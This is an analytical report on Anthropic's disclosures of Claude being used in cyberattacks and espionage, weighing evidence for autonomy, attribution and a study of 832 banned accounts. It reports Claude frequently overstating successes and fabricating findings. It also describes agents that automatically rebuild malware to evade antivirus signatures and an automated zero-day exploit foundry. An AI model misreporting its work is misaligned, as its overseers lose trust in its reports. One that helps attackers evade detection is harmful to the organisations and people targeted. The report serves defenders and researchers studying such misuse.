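The checking was necessary because Claude often reported successes that had not happened. It claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says in the full report that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and "occasionally" fabricated data, but in the blog post it says only that Claude occasionally invented logins or claimed to have found secrets that were public. Graham testified, in line with the full report, that false claims were frequent.

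Some of these errors would have been easy to catch, since trying a login shows whether it works. A harmless document that Claude labelled valuable is harder to spot, because someone who knows the subject has to read it. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all of Claude's results carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It does not say how long the checking took, which would affect both the 80–90% figure and the estimate of ten people.

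The group also relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which defenders use too. Its own programming connected these tools to Claude. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign applied existing attack techniques at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. This worried Anthropic because other groups could get the same tools and less experienced ones might now carry out attacks of this size, but several outside researchers drew the opposite conclusion.

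### The dispute over the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn the day after publication that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes a Mastodon post in which he added that the operational impact should probably be zero. On his view, an organisation that can already detect a common network scanner can still detect it when Claude runs it.

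Anthropic does not dispute that the techniques were familiar. It claims that Claude reduced the human labour involved. Klein said that a human operator had been able to "scale themselves fairly dramatically". Michael Coates, who invests in security companies and testified alongside Graham, argued that faster attacks give defenders less time to respond, and that cheaper ones will reach small businesses that nobody would previously have put so much effort into attacking. Beaumont's point therefore holds for well-defended organisations, but it is less reassuring for a company that receives an alert at night and reads it the next morning.

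The campaign's results do not settle this. SC Media calculated a success rate of roughly 10 to 17% and noted that it could reflect either good defences or a weak method. It would help to know how often the same group succeeds without AI, but nobody has published that. A low rate also matters less to attackers if each attempt takes only minutes of their attention.

Researchers also doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic said. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* summarises interviews from several publications in which researchers said that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were.

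Part of this disagreement is about wording. Anthropic's blog post describes a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is probably the fairest short description because humans approved each important step.

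The report also leaves unclear whether Claude or the software around it directed the attacks. In one passage, Anthropic says Claude divided the attacks into tasks for other copies of Claude. In the next, it describes Claude as executing instructions while that software moved the attack from phase to phase. If ordinary code written by the operators decided what came next, Claude had less autonomy than "orchestrated" suggests.

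The doubt that agents could do this kind of work was already questionable in 2025. Earlier that year, researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations in which agents worked on several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision, and said that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. It is now hard to argue that agents cannot do this work, but the later cases don't show how much of it they did in September 2025.

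Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a "marketing stunt" in a post quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published open models, so neither side was disinterested. Anthropic did use the case politically when Graham cited it in asking Congress for government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat information and continued limits on chip exports to China. That political use is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't make Anthropic's account false.

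Others wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker could watch them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought they might have wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used Claude because American models were the best available, which Graham credited to the export controls. The spies used a network to hide their location, which made them harder to catch, so the evidence fits Graham's explanation better than Saade's.

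### Which objections Anthropic has answered

The most practical complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so organisations could not search their own records for signs of GTG-1002. A researcher writing as "djnn" said readers should expect any report of this type to include such indicators, the tools used and a list of MITRE ATT&CK techniques. The Stack pointed to two reports from October 2025 on suspected Chinese hackers who used AI. The security company Volexity had included indicators in its report, and OpenAI had mapped behaviour to ATT&CK in the other.

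Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham confirmed this in December and said that other AI companies had received the indicators. Private sharing may have helped these partners protect themselves and their customers, but it did not help organisations without such agreements or add to the thin public evidence.

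Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for several of its new cases, which was a change in practice. Martin reported that security experts had largely applauded the report. The change addresses the general complaint about Anthropic's reporting and suggests that the complaint was reasonable. But the report has no indicators for the 2025 campaign, so the complaint about GTG-1002 remains unanswered. If the group used the same servers elsewhere, most organisations still cannot learn this from Anthropic's publications.

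MITRE has supplied the missing list of techniques, linking the campaign to about two dozen known methods. The list helps defenders see which of their existing protections apply, and it supports Beaumont's view that most of the methods were familiar. But MITRE drew the list from Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

Indicators could not have settled the argument about autonomy anyway. A server address can show that an attacker was in a network, and the victim's logs can show how fast the attacker moved, but neither can show whether a person or Claude chose the next step. To determine that, outsiders would need records of the exchanges between the operators, their software and Claude, including the failures that Easterly asked about. Anthropic has published no such records for this campaign, so outsiders still cannot verify its estimate of Claude's share.

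## June 2026: a study of 832 banned accounts

The best evidence on ordinary misuse is a June 2026 study in which Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A single operation can't show how common such operations are, and Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical misuse.

### How Anthropic chose and classified the accounts

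Anthropic found the accounts through its automatic safeguards and through investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. It banned other accounts during the year but does not say how many. Guru and colleagues selected these 832 because they knew enough about each user's activity to classify it. This selection may over-represent people who used Claude heavily or in ways that leave a detailed record.

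The study summarised each account's activity, picked out the methods described in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as spreading through a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as logging in to other machines with a stolen password.

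This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 distinct techniques, so Guru and colleagues seem to have counted each technique once per account. If so, someone who asked for one password-cracking script looks the same in these figures as someone who cracked passwords every day for a month.

The counts also depend on what the person classifying the techniques knows. Guru and colleagues found 30 techniques in the GTG-1002 campaign, while MITRE, working from outside, identified about two dozen.

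### What the accounts used Claude for

Writing malware was the most common specific use, at 560 accounts, or 67.3%. Many accounts appear in several rows of this table:

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | about 55% |
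| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% |
| Spreading through a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the yearly report on data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon, includes an analysis of 793 actors from the first 11 months of Anthropic's data. It explains that the classification covers both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had Claude carry it out. The 55.9% for collecting data would therefore include both a user who asked for a program that steals files and GTG-2002, for whom Claude Code copied files directly. It does not mean that Claude was inside a victim's computer in more than half of the cases.

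Guru and colleagues conclude that most people used Claude to prepare attacks and far fewer used it to make live decisions inside a network. Only 8.7% of all observations involved lateral movement, privilege escalation (getting more powerful access), data theft over the network or "impact", ATT&CK's term for damage such as encrypting files. On this evidence, the March 2025 novice was a much more typical user than GTG-2002.

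Verizon also checked whether Claude was helping attackers do anything unusual. For each observation, it counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used the same technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This supports Kevin Beaumont's point that the methods in GTG-1002 were familiar, and extends it to several hundred ordinary cases. The comparison cannot rule out new methods, though, because ATT&CK lists only techniques already documented.

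Phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network. But phishing's share of break-ins in Verizon's incident data has barely changed in the past few years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful. That is reasonable, but phishing's share can stay level while the number of attacks grows, and Verizon's data doesn't cover fraud against individuals.

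### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave every account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It is the sum of three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent, technical skill, links to known attackers and efforts to avoid detection. Claude itself grades the skill, based on the user's prompts and tools.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the requested harm, and how the person used it. Claude Code and direct access through the API score higher than the chatbot because they make automation easier.
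- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement, as judged by automatic classifiers and investigators.

Security risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice someone who has built working malware even if there is no known victim yet. The resulting score measures how concerning a case of misuse is. They acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and a high score doesn't show that there was a victim.

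### Why more accounts reached medium risk

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations.

Almost all of this change must be from low to medium, because Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of its 793 actors, at most seven, were in the high or critical categories. The cutoff between low and medium is near the middle of the accounts' scores, so a rise of a few points in the typical score could move many accounts from low to medium.

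The techniques changed much less than the scores. Account discovery, or finding out what user accounts exist on a system, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. The development of attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this shift "subtle", and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary published the same day, describes the same figures more strongly, as a move from gaining access towards activity inside the network. The figures do show a shift in that direction, but they are too small to explain most of the rise in risk on their own.

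Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The score relies partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so changes to those could also have affected it. Improvements in Claude are another possible cause. Part of the score reflects how much harm the model could enable, so the same request could score higher with a newer model. That would be a real increase in risk, but not evidence that attackers had changed their requests.

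### Does orchestration matter more than skill?

Guru and colleagues write that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". They say the most dangerous actors stand out because of the software they build around a model. Elsewhere in the study, they instead predict that such software "will become" the main difference once more attackers use AI inside networks.

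The claim about skill has some statistical support. Skill counts toward the score, which could make it look more important than it is, so Guru and colleagues compared skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled 20.

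The study also reports that removing skill hardly changed the ranking of the accounts and left the top six in the same order. But skill is only one of four ingredients in a 35-point part of the score, so removing it would probably have little effect on the ranking even if skill mattered a good deal.

There are other reasons skill might look less important than it is. Claude can judge skill only from what a user types and which tools they use, and an expert who leaves the work to an agent may type very little. The most skilled attackers may also have avoided detection and so be missing from the data.

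More fundamentally, much of the score depends on what the AI contributed. A skilled hacker who does the hardest parts alone could score lower than a beginner who gets Claude to do everything, even if the hacker is more dangerous. The rating method therefore partly builds in the conclusion, because it was designed to measure risk from AI assistance rather than an attacker's overall ability.

The extra points for Claude Code and the API could also have created a difference in risk by themselves, but they do not seem to have done so. About 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, and Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chatbot, only the API or only coding tools.

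The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score so well. This result is hard to interpret because Guru and colleagues also write that lateral movement and similar activities carry "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If the score awards extra points for these techniques, we would expect people who used them to score higher. The phrase may instead mean only that such people had high scores on average, in which case the finding is more informative.

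Lateral movement doesn't show that Claude orchestrated an attack, because a person can ask Claude for help with each step and type every command by hand. Guru and colleagues don't measure orchestration across the 832 accounts, and they note that ATT&CK had no category for it. Their main evidence on orchestration is GTG-1002, which got the maximum score of 100, although several low-risk actors also used more than 30 techniques.

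GTG-1002 shows that counting techniques is a poor way to recognise a dangerous actor, but it is a bad example for separating orchestration from skill. The three parts add up to exactly 100, so the group must have received full marks in each, including the part that contains technical skill. Unless full marks in that part are possible without technical skill, the group also got the top grade for skill. This fits Klein's remark about how hard the orchestration software was to build.

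The study therefore supports the view that skill, at least as Claude graded it, is a poor guide to how much risk AI adds. It is plausible that orchestration is now the better guide, but this is mostly an inference from one case. A proper test would have someone rate the orchestration in every account without seeing the account's risk score, then compare the ratings with a measure independent of that score, such as confirmed break-ins.

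MITRE has since filled some of the gap in its catalogue. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible. The April version had split the category for avoiding detection, the largest in the study, into hiding from defences and impairing them. Anyone who repeats the study with the current catalogue will have to allow for these changes when comparing the results.

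### What the study can show that single cases cannot

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, enough to show which kinds of misuse were common and which were rare. Their study makes it very unlikely that most of the criminals whose accounts Anthropic caught and could classify let Claude act on its own inside a network. Someone who had read only about GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 might think that most criminals who misuse Claude do this.

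The study is much weaker evidence about attackers in general, because all 832 accounts used Claude. People who prefer another company's models, or run an open model on their own computers, may behave differently. Nobody knows how many people misused Claude without being caught. If Anthropic's safeguards detect malware requests more easily than careful work inside a network, the true share of lateral movement could be well above 6.5%.

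Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% can't establish that, because it is a change in the mix of banned accounts, not in the number of actors. Even a count of bans would depend on how hard Anthropic looked for offenders as well as how many there were.

The study also does not measure harm. It does not total victims, stolen records or money lost, and the impact part of the score includes consequences that might have happened but did not. An account can count towards the 67.3% even if its malware never infected a computer.

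### Which published cases fall inside the study's year

GTG-1002 is the only published case that Guru and colleagues identify in their data. They add that a person directed the final download of the stolen files, which the November report had left unclear.

GTG-2002 also falls within the period, since Anthropic disrupted it in the summer of 2025. The ransomware seller and the Vietnam campaign probably do too, because Anthropic first reported them that August. The two hacking cases in the March 2025 report fall at the start of the period, if the AI Incident Database is right that Anthropic detected them that month. At least two of the North Korean hackers' accounts from October 2024 are too early, because Anthropic banned them immediately.

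The overlap with the September 2026 report ends in March 2026, so the study does not cover the most recent attacks.

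## September 2026: two espionage operations

Anthropic describes two of the six hacking groups in its September 2026 report as spies. GTG-20006, which the company links to Russia, stole emails, drone software and government records. GTG-10007, a team of Chinese speakers, put much of its effort into finding flaws in security products. Microsoft had studied some of GTG-20006's attacks before Anthropic published, but almost everything known about GTG-10007 comes from Anthropic.

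### How firmly Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Russia

Under the heading "Russian espionage", Anthropic writes more cautiously that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", Microsoft's name for a hacking group also called APT29 or Cozy Bear. The American and British governments attribute that group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic adds that one of the operators speaks Russian, and that the group's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage.

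This is weaker than the "high confidence" with which Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025, because evidence can be consistent with several explanations. A private contractor working for Russian intelligence, for example, might well speak the same language and attack the same targets. Jayaprakash, reporting for Reuters, kept to Anthropic's wording, but The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) called the group a Russian state-sponsored actor without qualification.

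The better evidence comes from Microsoft (2026), a 31 July report on a series of attacks through hotel Wi-Fi that Microsoft calls CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft attributes the attacks to a team it considers part of Midnight Blizzard, because the team's phishing and email extraction resembled those of an earlier Midnight Blizzard team, it approached people through commercial messaging apps, and it targeted similar victims. Microsoft also saw some resemblance to an operation by Forest Blizzard, a different Russian group, but decided that the overlaps with Midnight Blizzard mattered more. This leaves some doubt about which Russian group was responsible, but less about whether the group was Russian.

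Anthropic cites Microsoft's report, and Microsoft thanks Anthropic for its help with the investigation. The two companies' attributions are therefore closer to a single finding than to two separate ones, and most of the published evidence for it comes from Microsoft.

### What the group attacked and what it took

Anthropic says GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with some in the Middle East and Asia. The count includes organisations that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as in live attacks, so it is not a count of victims. CyberScoop overstates the finding by saying that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations.

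The figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the same account that the group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Those alone would exceed 20, without counting any drone companies or foreign ministries. Perhaps Anthropic counted only the organisations in which the group took further interest.

By a rough count based on the report's details, the group broke into about a dozen organisations at a minimum. It took mail from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental organisation. It also compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, and a government technology authority in North Africa. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, which may be among the eight.

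The drone industry was a recurring target, second only to Ukraine's government, military and diplomats. Besides the mailboxes, the hackers targeted a manufacturer of military drones and stole a complete software development kit for a vision system, which interprets a drone's camera images. They spent several days taking the system apart and recovered the product's design, a list of its hardware components, the names of its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. An enemy could use a list like that to find the supplier whose loss would hurt most. Martin writes that the hackers used Claude for this analysis. Anthropic does not say this directly, but it does say that the group used AI at every point in its operations.

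The group also spied on individuals. It took over WhatsApp accounts and quietly copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It gained access to people's live video through flaws in camera streaming services. Anthropic does not say whose cameras these were or what the hackers hoped to see.

Anthropic lists the theft in North Africa as an exception to this pattern. The hackers used stolen logins to enter the authority's network and then took over its central account server. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic calls the stolen material the authority's "full credential database", which would normally mean usernames and passwords. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) more plausibly treats it as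 a database of identity records, separate from the company registry data. Anthropic does not name the country or suggest a motive. An intelligence service could use such records to look people up or build false identities, but nothing published shows that this was the plan.

### What the group left to Claude

GTG-20006 ran most of its work through what Anthropic calls AI-driven workflows. Claude gathered public information on possible targets and built lists of people to phish. It researched and registered web addresses for fake sites, set up the servers behind them, sent the emails and watched for anyone who fell for them. Inside victims' systems, it ran commands, collected logins and spread through networks "under the actor's direction". It also extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

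Anthropic says the operators behind GTG-20006 stepped in mainly to revise Claude Code "skills", which are files of instructions for recurring tasks, when the workflows needed refining. It also says that a person made each targeting decision. Both can be true if the operators chose the victims and otherwise spent their time improving the workflows. Some tasks ran without human involvement once they were set up, such as the scheduled ones that renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage.

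### The hotel Wi-Fi attacks

An official at a ministry in Kyiv probably works on a network that specialists protect, but uses the hotel's Wi-Fi when staying abroad. GTG-20006 attacked the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and changed their settings so that guests' internet traffic passed through the group's own servers. Guests then saw prompts, such as one to install an update, that led to malware for Windows, Android or iPhones. The hackers also took guest information from hotel management systems and combined it with data from the guests' devices to decide whom to pursue further.

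Other researchers had noticed these attacks before anyone publicly blamed Russia. ThaiCERT's *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), a warning from Thailand's computer emergency team dated 27 July, describes fake login pages on hotel and conference-centre Wi-Fi in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, and says the attacks had reportedly begun in June. Four days later, Microsoft put the start in early May. Cimpanu's *Russia is behind the recent hotel WiFi hacks* (2026) notes that Microsoft found a far larger and more complex campaign than the security company ReliaQuest had described when it first reported the attacks.

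ReliaQuest thought the hackers wanted to get into business travellers' accounts. Anthropic says they were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. The difference probably comes from what each company could observe. ReliaQuest saw whom the attacks affected, and redirecting a hotel's traffic affects every guest. Anthropic could see some of what the operators asked Claude to do. If both are right, many travellers who were of no interest to Russian intelligence had their traffic diverted along with the few who were. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft says how many travellers were affected.

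Microsoft had not established how the hackers got into the Wi-Fi networks. It noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the hackers had access to some shared service rather than to one hotel at a time. Anthropic's account fits this suspicion well, since a single Wi-Fi company can serve many hotels. Anthropic says the hackers used compromised administrator logins at Wi-Fi companies, but does not say how they obtained them.

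### Malware that agents rebuilt after detection

Antivirus programs recognise a lot of malware by its "signature", a pattern that security companies extract from samples somebody has already caught. Once a signature exists, every computer that receives the update can block the program. The attacker must then change the program until the pattern no longer matches. GTG-20006 gave this job to AI agents, which worked in a loop:

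1. Agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware.
2. If one did, agents modified the malware and built a new version.
3. They repeated this until the products no longer flagged it.
4. The new version went to a temporary server, ready for victims' devices to download.

Claude had already rewritten detected malware in 2025, for the extortionist GTG-2002. In the Russian group's system, agents also noticed when malware was detected and started the rewrite, so nobody had to watch for security companies' updates.

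Anthropic says less about how the loop performed. It describes the system's purpose, writing that the agents "were designed to" keep going until the malware was undetected, but does not say how many times the loop ran, how long a round took or how often the agents failed. In another passage, it writes that "the actor used Claude" to find and change the parts that security products had flagged, so a person may have started some of the rebuilding. Malware that passed the agents' checks might also be caught by a product they could not test against, or by one of the same products a week later.

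### Have costs really shifted to defenders?

Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Spy agencies used to spend considerable time and money on custom tools, which they had to replace once defenders learned to recognise them and distributed a signature to everybody. If AI agents can replace the tools with little human work, attackers lose much less when a tool is detected, while defenders still have to find and study each new version and send out another update.

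The report then says that capable attackers can now evade detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them, "at least in theory". The qualifier is necessary because Anthropic has published no timings for either side. Defenders would always be behind if the agents needed an hour per version and a security company needed a day, but they might keep up if the agents often got stuck or the operators had to fix half the rebuilds by hand.

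At least one such group could already replace exposed malware within days. *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be* (Shields, 2025) reports that COLDRIVER, another Russian state-sponsored group, was using new malware five days after Google exposed its existing malware in May 2025. Google never saw the old program again. Shields does not know how long the replacement had been in development, so COLDRIVER may have had it in reserve. Even so, defenders facing a well-funded group could not count on a detection to disrupt it for more than a few days. An automatic loop might shorten those days to hours, though for a group with spare malware ready, it might save labour more than time.

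GTG-20006's operators also apparently did not rely on producing new malware versions before defenders could detect them. Some of their malware stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates, so that new signatures would never arrive. This would help any attacker, but it would matter less to one who could always produce a new version first.

Signatures are also only one kind of defence. Security software can look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program interfering with the computer's antivirus protection, and a new version of the malware will often have to behave in much the same way as the old one. Microsoft lists several detections of this kind for the hotel attacks, although one of the hackers' programs contained measures against Microsoft's behavioural detection. Other defences don't depend on recognising the malware. Microsoft advises companies to block the sign-in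 method that the group abused in its phishing, and travellers to refuse any update a hotel network offers them. The group also stole a lot of its email through hijacked accounts, which a signature for its malware would not have prevented.

Anthropic's claim is therefore convincing in a narrower form. Replacing detected malware has very probably become easier for GTG-20006, and organisations that depend mainly on signatures are worse off. Anthropic partly says this when it warns about relying on "static detections alone". It has not shown that defenders in general can no longer keep up.

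### What Microsoft's report corroborates

Microsoft sees attacks from the victims' side, on Windows computers and in Microsoft 365 accounts, and obtained samples of the malware. Its report can therefore confirm some things that Anthropic could not easily establish alone.

| Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 | Microsoft's report |
|---|---|
| The group redirected hotel guests' traffic and offered malware as updates | Supports this in detail |
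| The group is linked to Midnight Blizzard | Supports this, with technical reasons |
| It phished for cloud email accounts and stole mail | Supports this |
| It infected Windows, Android and iPhone devices | Confirms Windows, found signs of Android, does not mention iPhones |
| It compromised at least three Wi-Fi companies | Suspected access to shared services |
| It used AI at every stage | Says AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations |
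| Agents rebuilt malware automatically after detection | Saw the malware change rapidly, but does not mention an automatic loop |
| It stole drone technology, WhatsApp conversations and North African identity records | Does not mention these thefts |

Anthropic and Microsoft were almost certainly looking at the same group. Both describe the hotel method, and one program on Anthropic's list of the group's malware has nearly the same name as a fake service Microsoft found on infected computers.

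Microsoft's support for the claim that the hackers used AI is fairly general. It publishes one specific piece of evidence, a program with thorough comments in a consistent style, some of which explain how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft says the author "might have" had help from AI. The comments fit Anthropic's account of malware that Claude kept adjusting to security products, but a careful human programmer could also have written them. Microsoft does not name the model the group used. It thanks OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which could mean that the hackers used more than one company's models, or just that OpenAI had useful information.

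Anthropic gives no dates for this case, but Microsoft traces the team's AI-assisted operations back to February 2026 and considered the hotel attacks ongoing at the end of July. The group was therefore active for at least five months. Anthropic has not said when it banned the accounts, so it is unknown how much of that time the group spent using Claude.

The outside evidence for the hotel attacks and the phishing is good, and the evidence for the link to Russia is reasonable. Readers still have to rely on Anthropic for the thefts in the last row of the table and for how the malware loop worked.

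### GTG-10007: students, security products and fifty targets

Anthropic believes that the operators of GTG-10007 live in Changsha, the capital of China's Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic does not say how many other operators there were, though CyberScoop describes the operation as the work of "two Chinese undergraduates".

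The students were not beginners, if one of them was a plausible candidate for a professional hacking job. They had also built a system to coordinate Claude's work, with a lead agent and a lasting memory for target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions. The group ran five lines of work in parallel: breaking into systems, scouting foreign governments' networks, researching flaws in security products, developing malware, and collecting public information in bulk.

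The group targeted about fifty organisations in education, retail, energy, technology, healthcare, finance, manufacturing and government. As with GTG-20006, the number of known victims is much smaller. Part of the reconnaissance ran continuously, and each round of scanning added targets for the next, so an organisation could end up on the list without anyone choosing it.

Anthropic describes three successful cases. The group broke into an education technology company and took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from its cloud storage. It got into the live systems of a retail company and showed that it could change them. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not say how many citizens were affected, or whether the group did anything with its access to the retailer.

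### Possible flaws and validated ones

The group's search for software flaws worried Anthropic more than anything else in the case. Attackers have traditionally had a limited supply of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The most valuable exploits use a "zero-day", a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about. Finding one can take an expert weeks or months. Anthropic says GTG-10007 set up an "exploit foundry" that let Claude look for zero-days around the clock.

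Agents took the software from a security or network device and read through it for weaknesses. When an agent found a possible flaw, it wrote an exploit and tried it on a copy of the product in the group's own lab. If the exploit failed, the agent revised it and tried again. Successful exploits went into a private collection.

The lab was important because Claude tended to report successes that had not happened, which had caused problems for GTG-1002. A model can easily conclude wrongly that a piece of code is vulnerable, but it is much less likely to be wrong about whether an exploit works if it can test the exploit on the product itself. The operators seem to have known about the problem, since they also instructed their agents to require evidence for each finding.

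Anthropic reports several results, and they differ in strength:

- One workflow, which examined network devices, produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month". Anthropic does not say how many of these turned out to be real.
- Long research into a major security product produced "multiple" previously unknown flaws that the operators validated in their lab. Anthropic gives no exact number and does not name the product.
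- The same research produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices. Anthropic does not say whether all of these used new flaws.

The figure of a dozen is the least certain. CyberScoop called these findings "potential" zero-days. The Hacker News combined separate results when it wrote that the programme produced working exploits for previously unknown flaws in network and security appliances. The group probably had at least a few real zero-days in one security product, working exploits for several other devices, and a list of further leads.

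The hackers also did the validation themselves. Anthropic does not report that the products' makers have publicly confirmed the flaws, or say whether they have fixed them. An exploit that worked in the lab may fail against a real organisation, where the device may have different settings and other defences around it. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same types of device at several government organisations around the world, but reports no resulting break-in.

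Still, a few validated flaws are serious, particularly because organisations install the product to detect intruders. An attacker who can get past it may be able to work in a network unseen. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), which covers January to June, independently found that China-aligned groups were using generative AI to improve exploits and build malware. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, but the roundup describes such groups in general and does not confirm anything about GTG-10007.

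### Thirteen agents that collected public information

GTG-10007 also ran thirteen agents on a schedule to find and download material from websites. They collected military doctrine, official publications, regional defence news, policy papers, contract notices from the American military and government, and social media posts. A second system summarised and scored this material, wrote it up in the style of intelligence reports and delivered the reports to a web portal. Anthropic says the collection continued unattended while the operators were away.

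Most of this activity involved public material, so it was not hacking in the usual sense. The agents got around measures that websites use to block automated visitors, but journalists, researchers and companies also scrape websites on a large scale. Any harm depended on who read the reports. A portal suggests that the group expected readers, but Anthropic does not say who they were.

### How well "espionage" fits GTG-10007

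Anthropic calls the case "a sustained espionage operation" and says the collected material matched "state intelligence priorities". The Hacker News refers more specifically to Beijing's priorities. But Anthropic never says that a government ordered or paid for the work, and it uses the phrase "state-nexus espionage operator" only for the Russian group.

The group's choice of victims makes the label harder to accept. Its automatic workflows targeted organisations around the world, but Anthropic says the operators "concentrated hands-on efforts exclusively on domestic China victims". The education company and the retailer were therefore probably Chinese, though Anthropic does not give their nationality. Chinese intelligence would not normally need students to break into a Chinese retailer, because the state has other ways to get information from companies on its territory.

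The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the theft from the Southeast Asian agency. If the operators did no hands-on work outside China, presumably either an automatic workflow retrieved the citizens' records or the records were so poorly protected that nobody had to break in. The second explanation is possible, because Anthropic says the group "targeted" this agency but "compromised" the education company. In that case, the theft would be the group's only known success against a foreign government, and a rather minor hack.

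Other explanations fit much of the evidence. The operators may have been freelancers who hoped to sell exploits and reports to the state or its contractors. In that case they could have practised on companies at home and scanned foreign governments to see what was possible. A student seeking a job in offensive hacking would also have had a reason to collect exploits. Ordinary crime is a third possibility, since students' personal data can be sold, but it would not explain why the operators wanted thirteen agents to read about military doctrine.

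The foreign reconnaissance, the attempts against government devices and the intelligence-style reports look like preparation for spying, and perhaps its early stages. "Espionage" fairly describes the purpose of this part of the programme, but it is a poor label for the two confirmed break-ins at companies. There is also little basis for calling GTG-10007 a state operation without a known customer. For GTG-20006, the targets, the thefts and Microsoft's evidence all point to the same kind of employer.

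## September 2026: data theft and extortion by ShinyHunters affiliates

GTG-50014's motive is much clearer than GTG-10007's. The label covers several criminals who stole companies' data to sell it or to demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group already well known to the police.

### Who ShinyHunters are, and what "pay or leak" means

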